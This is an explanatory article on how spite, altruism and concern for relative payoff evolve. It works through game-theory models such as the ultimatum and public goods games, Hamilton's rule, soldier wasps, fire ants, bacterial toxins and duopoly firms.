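# Spite and altruism as evolutionary strategies: how concern for relative payoff affects fairness and cooperation

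## What spite, altruism and relative payoff mean, and the games used to study them

In evolutionary biology and game theory, altruism is behaviour that helps another individual but leaves the actor worse off. Spite harms another individual and also leaves the actor worse off. Both are hard to explain if natural selection, or self-interest, favours behaviour that benefits the actor. Researchers study them largely through games, which are small, exactly specified interactions in which each player's choice affects what the others receive. A player's material payoff is what they get from the game, such as money, food or offspring, not counting any feelings about the other players.

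### Four kinds of social act

The biologist W. D. Hamilton classified social acts by whether they raise or lower the payoff of the actor and of the recipient. He named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed the term "mutual benefit" for acts that raise both payoffs, which earlier writers had called by several competing names.

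| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: two colleagues share a car to work and split the fuel | Selfishness: a driver takes the parking space another driver was waiting for |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism: someone gives an afternoon to help a stranger move house | Spite: a divorcing spouse spends more on lawyers than the furniture is worth, so that the other cannot have it |

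Whether an act is spiteful depends on how one counts its gains and losses. West and colleagues count them over the actor's whole lifetime, which removes many apparent cases of spite. Western gulls and herring gulls, for example, kill their neighbours' chicks without eating them. Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2001), in *Spite*, list this among acts that biologists have wrongly called spiteful, since the killer's own offspring probably face less competition afterwards. The stage of life at which one counts offspring also matters. An act that reduces the number of young an animal produces is still selfish if it increases the number that reach adulthood. Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter, in *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism*, point out that this can happen when the act thins out the young's competitors.

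West and colleagues also count gains and losses in absolute terms, not relative to the actor's neighbours. So someone who burns $1 of his own money to burn $5 of a rival's acts spitefully, even though he gains $4 relative to the rival. A player's relative payoff is his material payoff minus the other player's or, in a larger group, minus the average of the others'.

Researchers differ on whether harming someone at no loss to oneself counts as spite. The stricter definition in the table requires both sides to lose, but Foster and colleagues count such harm as "weak" spite, and many laboratory experiments let people destroy a stranger's earnings for free. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, object that this design departs from the standard definition and may have exaggerated how spiteful people are.

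### An act, a strategy and a preference

People apply the word "spite" to a single act, to a strategy and to a preference. A strategy is a rule of behaviour that an individual inherits or copies from others. It is spiteful if following it harms both the individual and others, even if the individual feels nothing. A preference is what someone wants. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) note in *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* that biologists use "altruism" and "spite" to describe how behaviour affects fitness, while economists use them to describe the motives behind it.

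Economists usually write the preference as a sum:

utility = own material payoff + w × the other's material payoff

The number w is the weight a player puts on the other's payoff when adding it to his own. A player with w = 0 is selfish in the ordinary sense. A player with w = 0.5 values a dollar in the other's pocket at fifty cents of his own, and one with w = −0.5 would pay up to fifty cents to make the other lose a dollar. At w = −1 the sum becomes his own payoff minus the other's, so he cares only about relative payoff. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, used this sum to study laboratory games. He kept w strictly between −1 and 1, on the assumption that nobody cares more about others than about himself, so pure concern for relative payoff is at the edge of his range. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, used the same sum.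 With more than two players, both economists apply w to the total of the others' payoffs, whereas relative payoff uses their average, so a given weight means something different in a large group under the two conventions.

A spiteful preference need not lead to a spiteful act. Suppose a player can keep an arrangement that pays him and a rival $5 each, or switch to one that pays him $6 and the rival $2. A player with w = −1 switches because his lead rises from zero to $4. A selfish player also switches, because $6 is more than $5. The act is selfish in both cases because the player gains $1 and gives up nothing to harm his rival.

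If the alternative is instead $4 for himself and nothing for the rival, the selfish player does not switch. The player with w = −1 gives up $1 to destroy $5, which is spite in every sense of the word. Any w below −0.2 is enough, since the harm is five times the cost. In general, a player will pay a cost c to inflict a harm h when w is lower than −c/h, so even mild ill will can lead to spite when the harm is large relative to the cost.

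Experiments can also detect spite by letting people harm others at no cost to themselves. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to hurt anonymous others without being detected. Most either did no harm or did as much as the rules allowed, and most were consistent from one round to the next. Because the harm was free, the results are evidence of what people want but don't show how much they would pay for it.

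### Two games

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. For example, if the proposer demands $8 out of $10 and the responder accepts, the responder gets $2.

A responder who cares only about money accepts, because $2 is more than nothing, and would accept five cents for the same reason. A proposer who expects this demands nearly everything. In the experiments Levine analysed, players stated their demands in steps of five cents, so the theory predicts a demand of at least $9.95. Game theorists call this solution subgame perfect because each player's choice is the best one available when he makes it.

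People do not play this way. In the final rounds of those experiments in four countries, most proposers demanded no more than $6, and responders rejected many demands that would have left them with some money. According to *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, the most common offer across experiments is half the sum, and responders usually refuse offers below 30 per cent.

*Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* explains generous offers as strategic, since a proposer who expects a low offer to be refused does better with a high one. If responders refuse $2 half the time, demanding $8 earns $4 on average, while an equal split that everybody accepts earns $5. An equal offer is therefore weak evidence of kindness.

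A responder who turns down $2 and will never meet the proposer again has paid $2 to make the proposer lose $8. This is a spiteful act by the definition in the table, but it doesn't show that the responder has a spiteful preference. *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues, 2014) examined how people who reject offers behave in the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other has no say. It found two distinct groups, who refuse the same offers for different reasons. One group divided the money fairly when nothing forced them to, while the other was spiteful.

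In the public goods game, each member of a group receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The pool then grows and is shared equally among all members, including those who put in nothing. Suppose four players have $10 each and the pool doubles. If all four contribute everything, the $40 pool becomes $80 and each player gets $20. If nobody contributes, each keeps $10. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the $30 pool becomes $60 and each player gets $15, but the free-rider also keeps the original $10 and finishes with $25.

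The marginal return, m, is the amount each member gets back from one unit contributed. Here m is 0.5, because each dollar contributed becomes two dollars, split four ways. A self-interested player contributes nothing, whatever the others do, because each dollar given brings back only fifty cents. Yet the group does best when everybody contributes. Levine notes that some people do contribute in experiments, even in groups of ten or more.

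Contributing is altruistic in this example, since each dollar contributed costs the giver a net fifty cents and gives each of the three others fifty cents. Withholding is selfish, but it would also suit a player with w = −1, because each dollar he contributes leaves him a dollar worse off relative to each of the others. So when a player withholds in the basic game, we can't tell whether he is indifferent to the others or wants to beat them.

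Levine observed that contributions to the pool suggest a positive w, while refusals in the ultimatum game suggest a negative one. To explain both, he supposed that any population contains some altruists and some spiteful players.

### Payoffs as success in spreading

Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours become common, without having to assume that anyone reasons about the game. Each individual has a strategy, and strategies that earn higher payoffs spread. Payoff can represent reproductive success, as when better-fed animals leave more young that behave as they did, or success in being imitated, as when farmers copy a prosperous neighbour. Alger and colleagues define fitness broadly enough to cover both, as the expected number of individuals in the next period who acquired their trait from a given individual. For an animal, this number includes the animal itself, if it survives,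 as well as its offspring.

The standard model of this process is the replicator dynamics. If a share x of the population uses some strategy, then

rate of change of x = x × (the strategy's average payoff − the population's average payoff)

A strategy that earns more than the average grows, and one that earns less shrinks.

The mini-ultimatum game is an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, an equal split and an unfair division in which the proposer demands a share d of the whole. *The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) studies a version in which each individual plays once as proposer and once as responder. The possible strategies include a self-interested one, which makes unfair offers and accepts any offer, and a spiteful one, which makes unfair offers but rejects them from others. If d is 0.9, a spiteful responder gives up 0.1 with each rejection to deprive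 the proposer of 0.9.

When two self-interested players meet, each gets 0.9 in one role and 0.1 in the other, for a total of 1. When two spiteful players meet, both get nothing. When a spiteful player meets a self-interested one, the spiteful player gets 0.9 in total and the self-interested player gets 0.1.

Suppose that half of a very large population is spiteful and that individuals meet at random. The self-interested earn an average payoff of 0.55 and the spiteful 0.45, so the population average is 0.50. The self-interested share therefore grows, at first by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 per unit of time. The gap of 0.1 between the two strategies is the payoff the spiteful lose by refusing. Spite dies out because this gap stays the same whatever the shares of the two strategies.

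The spiteful strategy dies out even though a spiteful player outscores its partner nine to one in every mixed encounter. Spiteful players' refusals hurt whoever makes the offer, including each other, so they give the strategy no advantage over its competitor. This result holds only if players meet at random in a very large population.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small number of mutants, individuals who do something else, cannot displace it. The self-interested strategy in the example is stable. In a population where everyone earns 1, a rare spiteful mutant earns 0.9, a mutant that offers equal splits and accepts anything earns 0.6, and one that offers equal splits and refuses unfair ones earns 0.5. A population made up entirely of that last type is not stable. Its members earn 1 from one another, but so does a mutant that offers equal splits and accepts anything, since there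 are no unfair offers to refuse. Selection therefore does not remove these mutants, and if enough of them accumulate by chance, unfair proposers can enter the population and do well.

### Fair offers and equal outcomes

Fairness in these games means offering an equal split. It describes the proposer's offer, not the players' final payoffs. If a proposer demands $8 of $10 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets $6 more than the responder, and together they have $10. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so their payoffs are equal even though the offer was unfair. Likewise, in a population where everyone made unfair offers and everyone refused them, all payoffs would be equal at zero.

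A responder with w = −1 would rather refuse, because trailing by $6 is worse for them than both players getting nothing. But someone who simply dislikes inequality would refuse too. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, conclude that people who pay to harm others often want to equalise payoffs or to raise their own above the target's. The ultimatum game is poorly suited to distinguishing these two motives, because a responder who refuses can draw level with the proposer but never get ahead.

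So a fair offer may come from a proposer who doesn't care about the responder, and an equal outcome may mean that the responder rejected an unfair offer and both got nothing. Forber and Smead argue that conditions which favour spite can even make fair offers more common. The question is when wanting to do better than others leads players to act fairly or cooperate, and how much they lose when offers are refused and payoffs destroyed.

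## How meeting one's own type or other types lets altruism or spite spread

In the mini-ultimatum example, the spiteful strategy died out because players met at random, so spiteful players' refusals hurt spiteful and self-interested proposers equally. If altruists meet partners at random, their help likewise reaches altruists and non-altruists alike, but only altruists give up payoff to provide it. Both behaviours can spread when meetings are not random, but altruism must mainly benefit other altruists, and spite must mainly harm individuals who are not spiteful.

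### The two conditions

Assortment, r, measures how far meetings depart from random. For altruism, it is the probability that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the probability that a non-altruist's partner is one. It is zero when everyone meets at random, positive when individuals meet their own type more often than they would at random, and negative when they meet the other type more often.

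Suppose an altruist pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. On average an altruist receives b times its chance of having an altruistic partner, and pays c. A non-altruist receives b times its own chance of having an altruistic partner, and pays nothing. Subtracting the second payoff from the first leaves r × b − c, so altruists earn more, and altruism spreads, when

r > c/b

Suppose an altruist gives up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 4, so altruism spreads only if r exceeds 0.25. Half the population is altruistic. Altruists meet another altruist 70 per cent of the time and non-altruists meet one 30 per cent of the time, so r is the difference, 0.4. An altruist then receives 2.8 on average and gives up 1, for a net gain of 1.8, while a non-altruist gains 1.2.

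For spite, r compares the chances of meeting a spiteful partner. A spiteful individual pays c to take h away from its partner, and also loses h whenever its partner is spiteful. The others pay nothing but lose h whenever they meet a spiteful partner. They come off worse if they meet spiteful partners often enough to outweigh the cost of being spiteful, that is, when

−r > c/h

Suppose everyone starts with 10, and a spiteful act takes 1 from the actor and 5 from the partner, so spite spreads only if r is below −0.2. Half the population is spiteful. Spiteful individuals meet a spiteful partner 35 per cent of the time and the others do so 65 per cent of the time, so r is 0.35 − 0.65, or −0.3. The spiteful finish with 7.25 on average and the others with 6.75. Spite therefore spreads, even though both types end up with less than they started with. If it takes over, everyone finishes with 4.

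When a behaviour is rare, strongly negative assortment is much harder to achieve than strongly positive assortment. Rare altruists can still meet each other often, for example if they grow up among siblings who share the trait. Rare spiteful individuals seldom meet each other even by chance, so they gain almost nothing by avoiding each other, and most of the population never meets them. If 1 per cent of a large population is spiteful and no two spiteful individuals ever meet, r is only about −0.01. Spite could then spread only if it harmed the victim about a hundred times as much as it harmed the spiteful individual.

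### Hamilton's rule in both directions

Hamilton's rule is the genetic version of both conditions. A social behaviour spreads when

relatedness × effect on the recipient > cost to the actor

Relatedness compares the recipient with the average member of a reference population. It is positive if the recipient is more likely than average to carry the actor's genes, and negative if less likely. The r in the examples above is relatedness at whichever gene produces the behaviour. Help to a relative can satisfy the rule because relatedness and benefit are both positive. Harm to a negatively related individual can also satisfy it because both are negative, so their product is positive. In the spite example, −0.3 × −5 is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1.

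Hamilton first thought that selection could not favour spite, but changed his mind after discussions with George Price, as Foster and colleagues recount. Part of the difficulty was that biologists had come to interpret relatedness as the probability that two individuals inherited the same gene from a common ancestor, and a probability can't be negative. Gardner (2004), in *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, explains that relatedness is a regression coefficient, the slope of a line that predicts the recipient's genes from the actor's, so it can take any value, including negative ones.

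Hamilton still expected spite to be unimportant. In a large population, most members are not kin of any given individual and are very close to the population average, so their relatedness to that individual is only just below zero. Selection would therefore favor harming a stranger only if doing so barely reduced the actor's own fitness.

In 1975, the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed a different explanation, that spite could spread if the harm benefited a third individual related to the actor. Honeybees seem to be an example. Worker bees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat many of these eggs. Foster and colleagues put a worker's relatedness at 0.15 to another worker's son (her nephew) and 0.25 to the queen's son (her brother). If each nephew's death makes room for one brother, the worker gains 0.10 per egg, even though she is related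 to both males.

Foster and colleagues classed this behaviour as Wilson's kind of spite because the victim's relatedness was positive. Gardner reclassifies it as Hamilton's kind because the eggs compete only with others in the same colony, which makes the colony the right reference population. If half the male eggs are nephews and half are brothers, the worker's average relatedness to them is 0.20, so a nephew is 0.05 below average and a brother 0.05 above it. The worker gains 0.05 from removing the nephew and 0.05 from the brother who replaces him, again a total of 0.10.

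Lehmann and colleagues argue that the two explanations always describe the same process. They measure fitness as the number of offspring that reach adulthood, and assume that limited resources keep the population size constant. If one family raises fewer adults, others must raise more, so the effects of any behaviour on everyone's fitness, including the actor's, add up to zero. An act that reduces the actor's fitness and harms some individuals must therefore benefit others, and is altruistic towards them.

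They illustrate this with two grey adults and two white adults. Each would normally produce two young, and four of all the young survive. In one case, a grey adult gives up one of its own young to destroy both young of a white adult, which leaves the greys with three of the five remaining young. In the other case, the grey adult gives up one of its young to help the other grey adult raise five instead of two, so the greys have six of ten. Their share is 60 per cent either way, so the next generation has the same expected make-up.

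Hamilton counts the loss to less related individuals, while Wilson counts the gain to more related ones. Lehmann and colleagues show algebraically that the two versions of the rule are equivalent for predicting whether a behaviour spreads, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. An observer can still tell whether an animal is killing or feeding another, and Lehmann and colleagues regard the difference between helping and harming as more fundamental than the difference between altruism and spite.

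### Why it matters who takes the freed place

If harming a neighbour is useful because it frees resources for others, the benefit depends on who gets them. A larva that kills its neighbour gains if one of its siblings takes the food or nesting site, but gains nothing if a stranger from far away does. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, argue that spite therefore does best where individuals compete mainly with their neighbours, and that many earlier models in which spite succeeded had implicitly assumed such local competition.

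Local competition makes it harder for altruism to spread. If an individual helps a sibling raise more young, those young may only crowd out the young of its other siblings. When competition is global, the extra young from a group of altruists can spread into the wider population, while other groups outcompete a group weakened by spite.

Bacteria that poison their competitors provide a simple case. Let k be the share of a group that belongs to the toxin-maker's own clone, and let a be the share of competition that takes place within the group. The average competitor then has a relatedness of a × k to the toxin-maker, since clonemates count as 1 and everyone else as 0. Measured against this average, the victims' relatedness is

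−ak / (1 − ak)

If half the group are clonemates and all competition is local, the producer's relatedness to its victims is −1, and selection favors making the toxin if it harms them more than it harms the producer. If only half the competition is local, relatedness is about −0.33, so the harm to victims must be more than three times the harm to the producer. If none of it is local, relatedness is zero and selection doesn't favor making the toxin, however much harm it does.

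Gardner also predicts that spite should be most common at intermediate levels of kinship. Poisoning competitors helps almost no relatives when a bacterium's clone is a tiny part of the group, and there are no unrelated bacteria to poison when the clone fills it.

The share of the young that migrate matters for the same reason. Lehmann and colleagues modelled a species living in many small groups, where the young can recognise immigrants and harm them at a cost to their own survival. They considered groups of five breeding adults and a cost of 0.15 for each unit of harm. If fewer than about 19 per cent of the young migrate, the attackers' brothers and sisters take enough of the freed places that their parent ends up with more surviving offspring, so the harm is selfish from the parent's side. Between about 19 and 35 per cent, the parent loses offspring but her relatives in the group gain enough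 to make up for it, so the same attack is spiteful towards the immigrants' families and altruistic towards her neighbours. Above about 35 per cent, the behaviour does not spread.

In all these cases the attacker must be able to choose its victims. If it harms its neighbours indiscriminately, the victims are on average as closely related to it as the neighbours who benefit. The behaviour can then spread only if the attacker's own offspring gain enough from the reduced competition, as they may in a very small population, and such behaviour is selfish.

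### Soldier wasps

The parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* usually lays one male and one female egg inside the egg of a moth. Each wasp egg divides into a thousand or more genetically identical embryos, which feed on the growing caterpillar. Most become adult wasps, but some become soldiers, which never reproduce. Soldiers attack other parasites, and female soldiers also kill large numbers of their brothers. A female soldier is genetically identical to her sisters in the caterpillar but only an ordinary sibling to the males, so killing males leaves more food for much closer relatives.

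Gardner, Hardy and colleagues (2007) modelled this system in *Spiteful Soldiers and Sex Ratio Conflict in Polyembryonic Parasitoid Wasps* and concluded that the soldiers' main role is to settle a conflict over how many males survive, not to defend the brood. Their model predicts more conflict when more wasps leave to mate elsewhere. If all the wasps mate with siblings from the same caterpillar, the conflict disappears because brothers and sisters both do best with just enough males to fertilise the females.

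Experiments on whom the soldiers attack have produced contradictory results. In *Aggression by polyembryonic wasp soldiers correlates with kinship but not resource competition*, Giron, Dunn and colleagues (2004) found that soldiers attacked competitors more when they were less closely related, but that the intensity of competition for food made no difference. The result on food is not strong evidence against Gardner and West's theory, which concerns how local competition is, because larvae compete inside a single host whether food is scarce or plentiful. Gardner and colleagues also cite evidence that soldiers recognise relatives by the membrane around each larva. When experimenters removed the membrane, attacks no longer depended on relatedness.

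Ten years later, Dunn, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp*, found instead that soldiers of both sexes attacked closer relatives more often. In 244 trials, they placed a single soldier with a mass of opposite-sex embryos, varying relatedness by crossing wasps from the same strain or from different strains. The researchers suggest that low relatedness may signal that mates are scarce, which would make siblings of the other sex more valuable, or that the attacks are a by-product of the way soldiers recognise other species. They had to use soldiers that emerge late, which seem better suited to fighting other species than to attacking siblings. This makes the experiment a weak test of brother-killing, though it still casts doubt on the claim that soldiers spare their kin.

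Researchers also dispute whether the killed males lose anything. Otsuki, Uka and colleagues (2019), in *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive for the killed male*, estimate that killing 94 to 98 per cent of males is best for both sexes. A dead male leaves no offspring, but his surviving clonemates have more females to mate with. Males made up about 2 to 6 per cent of the adults in their Japanese broods, as their model predicted.

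That match is less decisive than it looks, because Gardner and colleagues also expect very few males when most mating is between siblings. Otsuki and colleagues assume that successful mating away from the host is negligible, which rules out a conflict of interest between brothers and sisters. But Gardner and colleagues cite work suggesting that the wasps inbreed only partly. Whether there is a conflict depends on how many males find mates elsewhere, and may vary by region. According to *Male soldiers are functional in the Japanese strain of a polyembryonic wasp*, male soldiers fight in Japan, while American males may have lost the ability.

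### Fire ants and bacterial toxins

In red fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*) colonies with several queens, workers that carry a particular genetic variant kill young queens that lack it. Biologists call such a variant a green beard, after a thought experiment in which a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them treat other bearded individuals differently. Relatedness at a green-beard gene depends on how common the gene is. If a carrier attacks only non-carriers, Foster and colleagues calculate its relatedness to its victims as −0.25 when a fifth of the population carries the gene and −4 when four fifths do.

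A gene for harming non-carriers spreads only when it is common enough, because each carrier's harm then falls on fewer victims. Suppose each carrier loses 1 unit to do 5 units of harm to non-carriers. If one individual in ten is a carrier, there are nine victims per carrier, and each loses about 0.56, which is less than the carrier loses. If half the population are carriers, each victim loses 5. In general, if a carrier loses c to do harm h, the gene spreads once its share of the population exceeds c/(c + h), which is one sixth here. Below that share the gene declines, so something else must explain how it becomes that common.

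Spite may spread in the fire ant for two reasons. The workers are sterile, so they lose no offspring by killing a queen, and the threshold is close to zero. For the same reason, the killing is spite only in the "weak" sense. Gardner adds that a colony has few queens, so a gene that is rare in the whole population can be common in one colony by chance.

Later research has shown that the variant is a supergene, a block of many genes that ants inherit together. *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* (Hettesheimer, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a chemical signal that only queens with the supergene carry, and tests whether workers kill males without the supergene. More than 83 per cent of the fertile adult males in the sample had the supergene, compared with the 50 per cent expected from ordinary inheritance. Yet workers did not selectively kill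 the males without it, and the imbalance was already present early in the pupal stage. An excess of carriers is therefore not, by itself, evidence of spite. The supergene also harms its carriers, because queens that inherit two copies die. Killing non-carriers helps the supergene spread but need not benefit the rest of the ant's genes.

Bacteriocins, the toxins in the example above, mostly kill bacteria of the maker's own species. Making them lowers the maker's fitness, and in *Escherichia coli* the cell has to die to release them. Clonemates survive because the toxin gene sits next to a gene for immunity, so the bacterium needs no separate way to recognise its kin. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on another toxin-producing species in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa*. Spiteful strains did better when competition was local than when it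 was global, and better at intermediate than at high relatedness, as Gardner and West had predicted. Because the experimenters set the scale of competition, this is more direct evidence than the field observations of ants and wasps.

Lehmann and colleagues would still call the toxin selfish because they treat the whole clone as the actor, and the clone gains even when the cell that bursts dies. They say the same of the wasp soldiers. Gardner and colleagues accept that calling the soldiers spiteful is partly a choice of terminology, and that altruism is also a valid description. They prefer "spite" because it draws attention to the harm and to experimentally testable differences between behaviours.

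### Recognition and choice among creatures that learn

The conditions r > c/b and −r > c/h depend on who meets whom, so they apply equally to habits that spread by imitation. But imitation often makes neighbours alike, which helps altruism spread and hinders spite. People who copy spite from their neighbours end up surrounded by other spiteful people, so the negative assortment that spite needs has to come from some other source.

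Recognition is one way to direct harm at other types. Suppose a group adopts a badge, such as an accent or a style of dress, and the habit of harming anyone without it. The arithmetic is the same as for the green beard, so the custom spreads by imitation only after its share passes c/(c + h). Cheating is easier than among the ants, whose supergene keeps the signal and the response together, because a person can adopt the accent and never harm anyone. Such a person avoids both being attacked and the cost of attacking, and so earns more than those who do the harming.

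Choosing partners can also make individuals meet some types more often than others, even without a badge that marks type. In one model, each individual is either social or spiteful. Two social individuals who meet get 1 each. A spiteful individual gives up some of its own payoff to reduce its partner's, and the two losses add up to 1. If it gives up 0.1, it gets 0.9 when it meets a social individual and leaves that partner with 0.1. Two spiteful individuals get nothing. In every round, each individual chooses someone to visit, and is more likely to return to those with whom it has earned well. From time to time, it compares itself with someone it meets often, and copies that individual's strategy if the other earned more per meeting in the previous round.

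Million-round simulations with 50 individuals always ended with all of them using the same strategy. When spiteful individuals inflicted enough harm relative to what they lost by inflicting it, that strategy was spite, even if only one individual was spiteful at the start. Spiteful and social individuals alike learned to visit social ones. Spiteful individuals soon received few visitors, but nearly all their remaining meetings were with social partners. Social individuals attracted visitors of both kinds and could not turn the spiteful ones away.

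As a result, social individuals mostly met their own type while spiteful individuals mostly met the other type. These tendencies roughly cancelled out, leaving average assortment close to zero. The condition −r > c/h was therefore not met, but spite still spread. The condition uses a single number to describe everyone's meetings, so it can fail when the types differ in whom they tend to meet.

A simplified version shows how spite can start to spread from one individual. The spiteful individual visits a social host and earns 0.9 from that meeting, its only one because nobody visits it. The host earns 0.1 from the same meeting and 1 from each of two others, since it also visits a social partner and typically receives another social visitor. Its average is 0.7, so it copies the spiteful visitor. With these payoffs, spite can be expected to invade whenever the harm is more than three times the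 cost.

The result depends heavily on how individuals learn. If they forget past partners very slowly, they keep visiting old contacts who have since turned spiteful, and spite does not take over. Spite also wins less regularly under a rule closer to biological reproduction, in which successful strategies leave more copies. The most important assumption is that individuals compare average earnings per meeting. When they compare total earnings, spite quickly dies out because spiteful individuals have few meetings. In the example, the host earned 2.1 in total and its spiteful visitor earned 0.9.

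## Why small populations reward doing better than others

Spite can spread when spiteful individuals meet the other type more often than they would by chance. In a small population, this happens automatically to a lone spiteful mutant because it cannot meet itself. Its chance of meeting a spiteful partner is zero, while everyone else's is 1/(N − 1) in a population of N. Assortment, the difference between these two chances, is therefore −1/(N − 1), which is negligible in a population of a million but −1/3 in a population of four.

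Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, worked out how this changes the behaviour that selection favours. Suppose that individuals meet in random pairs and all but one follow the same strategy. The mutant spreads if it earns more than the others do on average, so it can gain either by raising its own payoff or by lowering theirs. Its act affects only one of the N − 1 others, so taking 1 unit from its partner lowers their average by 1/(N − 1). Selection therefore favours the strategy that maximises

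own payoff − partner's payoff / (N − 1)

This is the sum that economists use for preferences, with w = −1/(N − 1), though the individuals need not feel anything about each other. Harming a partner by h at a cost of c pays when

c < h/(N − 1)

Suppose again that everyone starts with 10 and that a mutant's spiteful act takes 1 from the mutant and 5 from its partner. In a population of four, the mutant finishes with 9, its partner with 5 and the other two with 10. Those three average 8.33, so the mutant is ahead. In a population of six, the others average 9, which ties with the mutant. In a population of ten, they average 9.44 and the mutant is behind.

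In the population of four, spiteful individuals earn 0.67 more on average than the others no matter how common spite becomes, so spite takes over. The same condition applies to the mini-ultimatum example, where refusing an offer lowers the responder's payoff by 0.1 and the proposer's by 0.9. In that game, spiteful players earn more than self-interested ones in any population smaller than ten.

Behavior that harms others without lowering one's own payoff can enter a population of any finite size. Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, gives an example in which a mutant gets 2 against a resident, the same as residents get against each other, but the resident gets 0. The mutant therefore averages 2 and the residents average slightly less, even if there are a million of them. These mutants do badly against each other, so their number settles at three. Three individuals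 are a tiny share of a large population, but they could still help another kind of mutant that does well against them start to spread.

Individuals may also interact in groups larger than two. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, gives the general form of Schaffer's condition for a population of N divided into groups of n. A mutant affects the n − 1 other members of its group, so the weight on their average payoff is −(n − 1)/(N − 1). If everyone plays in a single group, n equals N and the weight is −1, so selection rewards only relative payoff, whatever the population size.

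### Equilibrium in relative payoffs

A strategy is finite-population stable if no single mutant can out-earn the players who use it. In a population of two, a player using such a strategy never earns less than an opponent who uses a different one. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, restate Schaffer's proof that these strategies are the equilibrium strategies of a second game, in which each player's payoff is his original payoff minus his opponent's. The second game is zero-sum because these two differences always add up to zero.

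When both players use a stable strategy, neither has a lead. If one of them switches, the stable strategy keeps the other from falling behind, so the player who switched cannot get ahead. The players are therefore in equilibrium in the second game. Conversely, if neither player can get ahead by switching away from a strategy, no mutant can out-earn it, so the strategy is stable.

A stable strategy always exists when there are only two strategies. With three or more, there may be none, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another.

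Duersch and colleagues use a small example to show how wasteful a stable strategy can be. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A** | 4 | 1 |
| **Player plays B** | 2 | 0 |

A player who cares only about his own payoff chooses A whatever the other does, since he gets 4 instead of 2 against A, and 1 instead of 0 against B. Two such players earn 4 each, the best outcome for both. If one switches to B, he gets 2 and the other gets 1. The switch lowers his own payoff by 2 but his opponent's by 3, so he is now ahead. If both play B, they earn nothing, but a player who switches back to A falls behind, getting 1 while the other gets 2. B is therefore the only stable strategy in a population of two.

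Adding a third player is enough to remove B's advantage over A. Suppose each player meets both of the others, and one plays B while the other two play A. The B player earns 2 in each meeting. Each A player earns 4 against the other A player and 1 against the B player, for an average of 2.5. Playing B lowers the player's own payoff by 2 per meeting, which now exceeds h/(N − 1), or 1.5.

A population of three that already plays B can nevertheless keep playing B. A single A player earns 1 in each meeting. Each B player earns 2 from the A player and nothing from the other B player, so the B players also average 1. In a population of four with one A player, the B players average only 0.67, so A can spread. The strategy that persists in a population of three may therefore depend on which was there first.

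### Firms that copy the most profitable rival

In a duopoly, two firms sell the same product and each decides how much to produce. Suppose production is free and the price is 1 minus total output. A firm that produces x when its rival produces y then earns

x(1 − x − y)

A selfish firm's best output is half of what its rival leaves of the market, or (1 − y)/2. When both firms follow this rule, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9. A firm with w = −1 maximises its lead over its rival instead, which works out as

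(x − x²) − (y − y²)

The rival's output does not affect the part that the firm controls, so the firm produces 1/2 whatever the rival does. If both firms do this, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing.

One firm can start this process alone. If it raises its output from 1/3 to 1/2 while its rival stays at 1/3, its profit falls from 0.111 to 0.083, but its rival's profit falls further, to 0.056. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) used this kind of case to argue against a conjecture he attributes to Friedman, that firms which survive competition behave as if they maximised profit. A firm with enough market power to affect its rivals can reduce its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than they are, because it reduces their chances more.

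The result depends on how many firms are outside the market. Ireland considers populations of firms divided among separate, identical markets. When each market is a duopoly, his condition gives the following stable outputs.

| Firms in the population | Weight on the rival's profit | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1/3 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.094 |
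| 10 | −1/9 | 0.346 | 0.308 | 0.107 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

A firm that floods its own market hurts its rival there but does not affect firms in other markets. If two of the four firms are in other markets, most of the advantage of hurting the rival disappears.

Firms can end up at the competitive output without wanting to beat anyone. *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996 working paper; published in *Econometrica* in 1997) studies firms in a single market that tend to copy successful rivals and occasionally try something else. In the long run they all produce the competitive ("Walrasian") output, the amount that maximises profit for a firm that takes the price as given. At that output the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

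This happens because all firms sell at the same price. If the price is above unit cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most, so the others copy it. If the price is below unit cost, the firm that sells the least loses the least, so the others copy that firm. In the duopoly, a firm that raises its output from 1/3 to 1/2 earns less than it did before but more than its rival, so the rival copies it. If one of them later cuts its output back to 1/3, its profit rises from 0 to 0.056, but its rival's rises to 0.083, so the firm that made the cut concludes it should produce 1/2 again.

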